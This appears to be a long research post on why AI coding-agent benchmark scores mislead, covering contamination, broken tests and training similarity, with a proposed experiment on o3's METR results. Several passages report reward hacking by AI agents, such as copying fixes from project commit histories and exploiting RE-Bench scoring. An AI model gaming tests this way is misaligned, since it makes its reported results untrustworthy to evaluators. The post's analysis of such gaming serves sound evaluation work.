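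Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested on the full benchmark by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score by 2.0 points and did not lower the other two models' scores. METR's test of DeepSeek-V3 with paraphrased science questions was reasonable for text-only questions, but the same test on a coding benchmark would not detect most of this effect.

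The disguise may also make the code harder to understand. Programmers use names to work out what code does, and "LedgerSuite" is a poor name for a set of database queries. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

That result weakly favours memory as the explanation. On Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about 24%. The same proportional drop from 19 successes would be only four or five tasks, little more than one standard error.

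Comparing scores on old and new tasks can overstate how much a model benefits from having seen the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the new tasks than on the original Verified tasks, but disguising the Verified tasks lowered its score by only 11.2 points. Much of the remaining 18.3-point gap is probably due to the new tasks being harder, though the model might still have recognised some of the disguised bugs.

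Agents also need fewer actions when the code is familiar. DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 46 actions on the original tasks and 100 on the disguised ones. In one example from Django, a web framework, an agent needed 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code to produce the same patch. With a tight limit on steps or tokens, the agent would have failed the disguised version, so familiarity could affect scores more under such limits.

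### Comparing public and private tasks

A model is unlikely to have trained on code that was never public. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects and 276 commercial tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Deng and colleagues published results for both sets.

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 |
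| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | −8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

GPT-5 at high effort leads Claude Opus 4.1 by 3.2 points on the public tasks but trails it by 2.1 points, or about six tasks, on the commercial ones.

The swing of 5.3 points would have a standard error of about 2.5 points if all the tasks were independent. But tasks from the same project are correlated, and applying the correlation of 0.037 that Qiu measured for such tasks raises the standard error to about 3.5 points. The reversal could therefore easily be chance.

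Even a real reversal would not show that GPT-5 had seen the public tasks. The private tasks may be harder, and Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of navigating company code. Opus 4.1 might also be better at that kind of work.

The test settings may differ too. The public scores in the table come from runs with a cost limit of $2 per task, and the paper doesn't say whether the commercial runs had the same limit. In its main public results, apparently without that limit, GPT-5 at high effort scored 41.8% and Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, so the limit alone may determine which of the two leads. Sonnet 4's drop on commercial code is 8.5 points if measured from its public score in the table and 33.6 points if measured from its main public score.

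A cleaner comparison would use SWE-Bench Pro's third set, 858 private tasks that Deng and colleagues designed to mirror the public ones. They are holding it back to check for overfitting later, and their paper reports no scores on it.

METR made a rougher comparison when it removed the public tasks, including all of RE-Bench, from its time-horizon suite. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell a lot, which could be due to contamination or to the model being strong at research engineering, the skill RE-Bench tests. Comparing public and private tasks within HCAST would avoid this ambiguity.

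Contamination also probably doesn't explain o3's weak RE-Bench average in April 2025, since having seen the tasks should have raised that score. Having seen HCAST tasks could instead have raised o3's HCAST score, but METR keeps most of those tasks private.

### Looking for solutions in transcripts

An agent's transcript can show that it is using a solution it remembers. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

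This is stronger evidence than a memory quiz because the model recalled the detail while working on the task. But it may have learned about the setting from Django's release notes, as a human developer might, without having seen the benchmark's patch. That knowledge would still give it an advantage over a model that relied only on the issue.

Transcripts can also show an agent finding the answer during the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. These histories record every change to the code and can include the fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes altering the benchmark's software so that agents couldn't find the answer in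 it. SWE-rebench disables web search in Claude Code and Codex.

Copying a fix from a project's history is closer to reward hacking than to contamination, because the answer comes from the test environment rather than the model's training data. It can still change a ranking if one model searches the history more often or if only some testers block access to it. However, programmers often read a project's history to understand a bug, so an auditor has to check whether the agent copied the fix.

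A model that solves a task after very little searching can also look as if it remembers the answer. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it solved. It may have remembered where the bug was, but more than 80% of Verified tasks need edits to only one file, and Liang and colleagues found that 27% of the issues mention the path of the file to change.

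### How broken tests change scores

The February 2026 audit also examined the quality of the tests. OpenAI selected 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

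In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, require a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs together, and the tests check all three even though the issue describes only one.

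Flaws like the one in the Pylint task can create a gap between the scores of two equally capable models. Suppose A and B can each fix 80% of the bugs in a benchmark, but the tests for 16% of the tasks require a name that the issue doesn't give. B never produces the name, so its score is 0.84 × 0.80, or 67%. A reproduces it from its training data half the time, which adds 0.16 × 0.80 × 0.5, or about 6 points, and brings its score to 74%. The gap could also arise without contamination if A happened to name functions more like the project's developers do.

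Such details can change scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks normally include a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests expect. When Deng and colleagues removed this information, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, which cut GPT-5's lead from 3.2 points to 0.2. Some of the drop may be fair, since the requirements also help an agent understand what it has to build.

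Tests can also be too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed Verified's tests were wrong.

#### Scores that are higher than they should be

A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most about 84% on Verified. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. At 97.0%, Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

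Exposure would explain this, since a model that had seen the original patch would know the required names. But models may also have become better at guessing what a project's developers would do, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too quick to call a task nearly impossible. Either way, the top three are only four tasks apart, so a few flawed tests could change their order. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

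In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It had checked the benchmark for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model had reproduced a complete patch. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Part of that rise may come from different test settings. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at medium effort with the $2 limit, and GPT-5 had already reached 41.8% at high effort, apparently without the limit.

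In the July audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Engineers separately reviewed the same tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this is an estimate for the whole public set.

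Here too, the best score is higher than the flaws should allow. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks. Excluding tasks whose main flaw is lenient tests, which make them easier to pass, the agents counted about 170 broken tasks and the engineers 180. The model must have passed at least 26 to 36 of these, even though their tests were too strict or their instructions were incomplete or misleading. A high score on this benchmark may therefore partly measure how well a model guesses unstated requirements, or how much it remembers.

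### What a clean audit can't rule out

A model could pass all of these checks even if its lead comes from training on similar tasks. For example, a company might train its model on thousands of bug reports and fixes from projects outside the benchmark. That training would also help on new and private tasks, and the transcripts would contain no memorized solutions.

Such training is practical, as tasks like SWE-bench's are suitable for reinforcement learning, according to earlier work cited by Deng and colleagues. Verified also covers a narrow range of work, which Epoch AI describes as mainly simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. A clean audit can show that a model probably hasn't seen particular tasks, but measuring how much it gained from similar ones requires control over its training.

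## Experiments that change a model's training

Researchers can train a model on one kind of task and see which of its scores change. This is more direct than looking for patterns in finished models, which the LessWrong test of task properties did without finding much. Some of the clearest results come from exam questions rather than agent tasks.

### The same practice for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted

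score = *r* + *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at the same computing power. *θ* was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same material and tested the models again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead almost vanished because the older models improved far more.

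| Comparison | Benchmark | Lead before equal practice | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra practice over those without | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with extra practice over those without | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Scores still rose steadily with computing power after the practice, so practice had not simply pushed every model to the same score. The study also created a gap on purpose by giving extra practice to copies of the older models. These copies pulled ahead of the originals by about as much as the newer models had, which is better evidence that practice causes the gap. Giving both groups more practice then removed the lead.

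Another test changed the form of the questions. Testers normally score ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) by checking which answer a model finds most probable, without listing the options. Newer and older models scored within about a point of each other in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Contamination is unlikely to explain these leads, because both versions used the same questions. Training on other multiple-choice questions reduced the leads to about a point.

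Giving the models equal practice also changed their rankings. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models, but afterward none of the three families was ahead at the same computing power.

### What equal practice leaves unequal

Giving two models the same extra practice can help separate differences in capability from differences in preparation, because practice helps less the more a model has already had. Suppose that unfamiliarity with a kind of task lowers a model's score by 20 points, and every 10,000 practice tasks halve that loss. Models A and B are equally capable, but A has already practised on 20,000 such tasks and B on none. A loses 5 points and B loses 20, so A leads by 15. After another 30,000 tasks each, A loses 0.6 points and B loses 2.5, so the lead shrinks to 1.9. If A were also 8 points more capable, those 8 points would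 remain in its lead.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method much more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks on that benchmark's own training questions. The average Kendall correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite order fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

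If these results carried over to agents, uneven preparation would account for about half of all reversals between benchmarks. It is very uncertain whether they would, because the models had 70 million to 14 billion parameters and almost all the benchmarks were multiple choice, a format some models had hardly been trained on.

The example with models A and B also assumes that both learn equally fast from the same practice, but real models may not. The choice of practice material also matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the source.

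They therefore developed a method that needs no separate training set. It trains the model first on a single example with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding whichever answer most of the model's attempts agree on. Before the method was applied, several models with extra reasoning training outscored the model they were built from, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the lead almost disappeared. The 27 points came from scores in the original papers, though, so differences in test settings may have contributed to that gap.

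One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after practice. These models had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think this improved the models' reasoning itself. Training can therefore produce a lasting difference in capability, as well as make a model more familiar with a test.

Equal practice also doesn't correct for differences in scaffolds, token budgets or reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a measure of a model's potential after adaptation, but someone who plans to use a model as it is needs its score without the extra practice. Outsiders can't run the same procedure on o3, because OpenAI has not released its weights.

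### Reinforcement learning in a single environment

The guess about o3 concerned the tasks OpenAI had trained it on. That training probably used reinforcement learning, which may transfer to other tasks differently than fine-tuning on examples does.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested how well training transfers between six domains: maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. It trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved readily at maths, code and science even when trained on another domain, which the paper attributes to these three subjects' large share of pretraining. Selecting training problems by difficulty improved results within a domain but harmed transfer to others. Because transfer is uneven, one copy of a model could beat another at maths but lose to it at logic if the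 two were trained on different domains.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this sort of reversal in agents. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each of five simulated environments, then tested every copy in all five. The tasks were finding a product in an online shop (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items from Minecraft (TextCraft), doing household chores (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI).

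| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

On average, a copy gained 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 in the others. For a 3-billion-parameter version, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Every copy ranked first in its own environment, so the ranking of any two copies of the same size reversed between their two training environments. Because all the copies of each size started out identical, this is clear evidence that training similarity alone can reverse a ranking.

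Training also raised scores in 28 of the 40 cases, across both model sizes, where a copy was tested in an unfamiliar environment. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18 points, probably because both environments involve searching. Training on BabyAI lowered that score by 18 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15 to 28.

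In these experiments, at least, harder tasks in a familiar environment caused much less trouble than a different kind of task. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17 to 78.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found less transfer in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. In their main comparison, they fine-tuned each copy of the model on example runs, then trained it with reinforcement learning in a single environment. Success rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the training environment and fell by 2 to 8 points in all 12 combinations with an unfamiliar environment. Another table in the paper implies that training in ALFWorld lowered success on WebShop by about 20 points instead of 8. Again, each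 copy was the best one in its own environment.

An obvious resemblance between two environments may not predict how well training on one transfers to the other. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, yet a model that scored 18% on SciWorld before training scored 10% after training on ALFWorld and 13% after training on Sokoban. The difference between the last two scores is small. Liu and colleagues found that the amount of text an agent had to read at each step and the length of the plans it needed predicted transfer better than realism or similar wording did. When they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, its average result in unfamiliar environments improved in all six comparisons.

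Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores by about 6 points in Xi and colleagues' experiments but lowered them by 8 or more in Liu and colleagues'. Transfer evidently depends on the base model and the training method as well as on the tasks.

### Broader transfer in coding

Household chores and online shopping differ far more from each other than HCAST and RE-Bench do. Coding experiments are a better comparison for those two benchmarks, and they show much broader transfer.

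In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, on 1,000 tasks that required changing existing software projects and 700 command-line tasks. Each attempt earned a reward equal to the share of hidden checks it passed, or zero if it broke something that had worked. After training, the model did better on all six benchmarks they tried.

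| Benchmark | Main difference from the training tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new scaffold | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, internet access | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 |
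| SWE-Marathon | Builds lasting hours, new scaffold | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |

The smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, which had the same format and style of scaffold as the training. If gains depended on narrow similarity to the training, this one should have been the largest. Mehta and colleagues think the model learned general working habits, such as checking every requirement and testing what the instructions ask for rather than what it has already built. The untrained model's failures on DeepSWE fit this account, since the median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature.

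The evidence is limited because the study used one training mix and one test run per benchmark. On SWE-Marathon, the gain was from one solved task to five, out of 20. The researchers also work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. Still, the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001), as is the improvement on benchmarks released after the company collected its training tasks (*p* = 0.004).

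Several other experiments also found transfer between kinds of technical work, though some used fine-tuning on recorded runs rather than reinforcement learning:

- *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on tasks unlike those in three coding benchmarks, and it gained 25.4, 7.9 and 5.1 points on them. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 32.4%, slightly above the 31.2% of a model of the same size that had trained on similar tasks.
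- *Terminal-Universe* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 10,300 runs from software projects. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47.0% to 50.0%, with similar gains in two scaffolds.
- *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) tested the other direction and found that training on terminal tasks also helped on SWE-bench.
- *ReTerm* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on terminal work and reports improvements on all four benchmarks it chose from other domains.

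Mehta and colleagues also cite their group's earlier work, in which training a model on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

These results don't rule out changes in ranking, because a model can improve on two benchmarks and still overtake a rival on only one of them if the gains are uneven. For example, a hypothetical rival that scores 68% on SWE-Bench Pro and 75% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would beat the untrained Kimi model on both. After training, Kimi would overtake the rival on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but still trail it on SWE-Bench Pro.

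#### Training on machine-learning tasks

Two studies used tasks closer to RE-Bench. *ML-Agent* (2025) trained an agent with reinforcement learning on machine-learning engineering. For its standard method, the paper reports gains of 7% to 34% on three training tasks and 0% to 52% on nine unseen ones. The median gain on the unseen tasks was under 2%, so a few of them accounted for most of the improvement.

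*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, on 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from data-science competitions. On 8 of the 12, the model's best results beat those of much larger models that had not had this training. On an essay-scoring task, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.75, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.79. Training on the test tasks themselves changed the ranking, though counting the best of 128 attempts also helped. The study therefore shows how much practice can improve a weak model, but not whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

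### How far this applies to frontier models

A small model in an unfamiliar environment may not know which commands are valid or what a finished task looks like. Learning this can add 50 points to its score, but a frontier model already knows how to use a command line. Frontier companies probably also train on many kinds of task at once. When Xi and colleagues trained one model on all five of their environments, in sequence or mixed together, it did well in all of them. Gaps between HCAST and RE-Bench are therefore unlikely to be as large as those in the single-environment experiments.

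Even a much smaller effect could change a close ranking. The larger model in those experiments gained 38 points more in its own environment than in the others. A tenth of that, about 4 points, is more than the margin between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

The Kimi result is probably the best guide to frontier coding models because of the model's size and the type of task. It suggests that practice on one kind of software task would help with most others. But it doesn't show how well a different training mix of the same size would have worked, so we can't tell how much the choice of tasks mattered.

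OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training tasks, so outsiders also can't tell which of these experiments o3's training most resembled. Similarity to a benchmark could even come from pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining documents by scoring their similarity to benchmark questions. Two models could therefore be unequally prepared for a benchmark before reinforcement learning begins.

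### A test of the o3 conjecture

Outsiders can't check whether o3's training tasks were more like HCAST's than RE-Bench's, but researchers could test whether such a difference would produce the pattern METR saw.

Researchers would start with two copies of one capable open-weight model. One copy would train on a mix like HCAST, with many software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that have a clear pass mark. The other would train on a mix like RE-Bench, with open-ended research problems where the agent tries to improve a continuous score. Both copies and the original model would then attempt held-out tasks of each kind with the same scaffold and token budget.

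#### Keeping the comparison fair

Giving both copies of the model equal numbers of attempts and tokens would be fairer than giving them equal machine time, because the question is about the content of the practice. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that running an agent's code once takes nearly 200 seconds on average in machine-learning engineering, whereas unit tests for ordinary software take seconds. With equal machine time, the copy trained on the RE-Bench-like mix would therefore get far fewer attempts. The two mixes should also cover similar task lengths, or length could explain the result.

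The researchers would have to keep the test tasks out of the training data while leaving in tasks of the same kind. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) shows one way to check for overlap, by comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find identical passages, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning.

RE-Bench's seven environments would be too few for this comparison. If the difference between the two copies has a standard deviation of 0.35 across tasks, as assumed earlier, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points with 100 HCAST-like tasks and seven RE-Bench tasks, and about 5 points with 100 tasks of each kind. Each mix would also need several training runs, since a single run's result may be partly luck.

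#### Reading the result

Let *H* be the score of the copy trained on the HCAST-like mix and *R* the score of the other copy, with 1 for the HCAST-like test and 2 for the RE-Bench-like test. The effect of training similarity is then

*I* = (*H*₁ − *R*₁) − (*H*₂ − *R*₂)

These invented scores show three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | HCAST-like test: *H*₁, *R*₁ | RE-Bench-like test: *H*₂, *R*₂ | *I*, in points |
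|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy leads on its own kind of task | 60%, 50% | 30%, 45% | 25 |
| Practice transfers almost fully | 60%, 59% | 44%, 45% | 2 |
| One mix is better for both | 60%, 50% | 45%, 35% | 0 |

The first outcome would support the conjecture, because the training mix alone would have reversed the ranking. A positive *I* without a reversal would support a weaker version, in which training similarity contributes to the gap but something else is needed to explain o3's low position.

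An *I* close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would count strongly against the conjecture. If a copy trained only on HCAST-like tasks did just as well on research problems, a partial resemblance to those tasks in OpenAI's much broader training could hardly have put o3 near the bottom of the RE-Bench chart. The third outcome would also count against the conjecture, because the better copy would have the same advantage on both kinds of task.

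The researchers should report average scores, pass rates and reward hacking separately. On METR's RE-Bench, o3 had a lower average score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but a higher pass rate, so relying on one measure could lead to the wrong conclusion. Practice on tasks like those in RE-Bench might also teach a model to exploit the scoring. If the copy given this practice lost its lead on research problems only when hacked runs were scored as zero, the result would favour the opposite explanation, that o3's training was too much like RE-Bench.

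OpenAI could test this more directly by retraining an early copy of o3, replacing the tasks that most resemble HCAST with an equal amount of other training tasks. It could then check whether the model's lead on HCAST shrank while its RE-Bench score held steady or rose.
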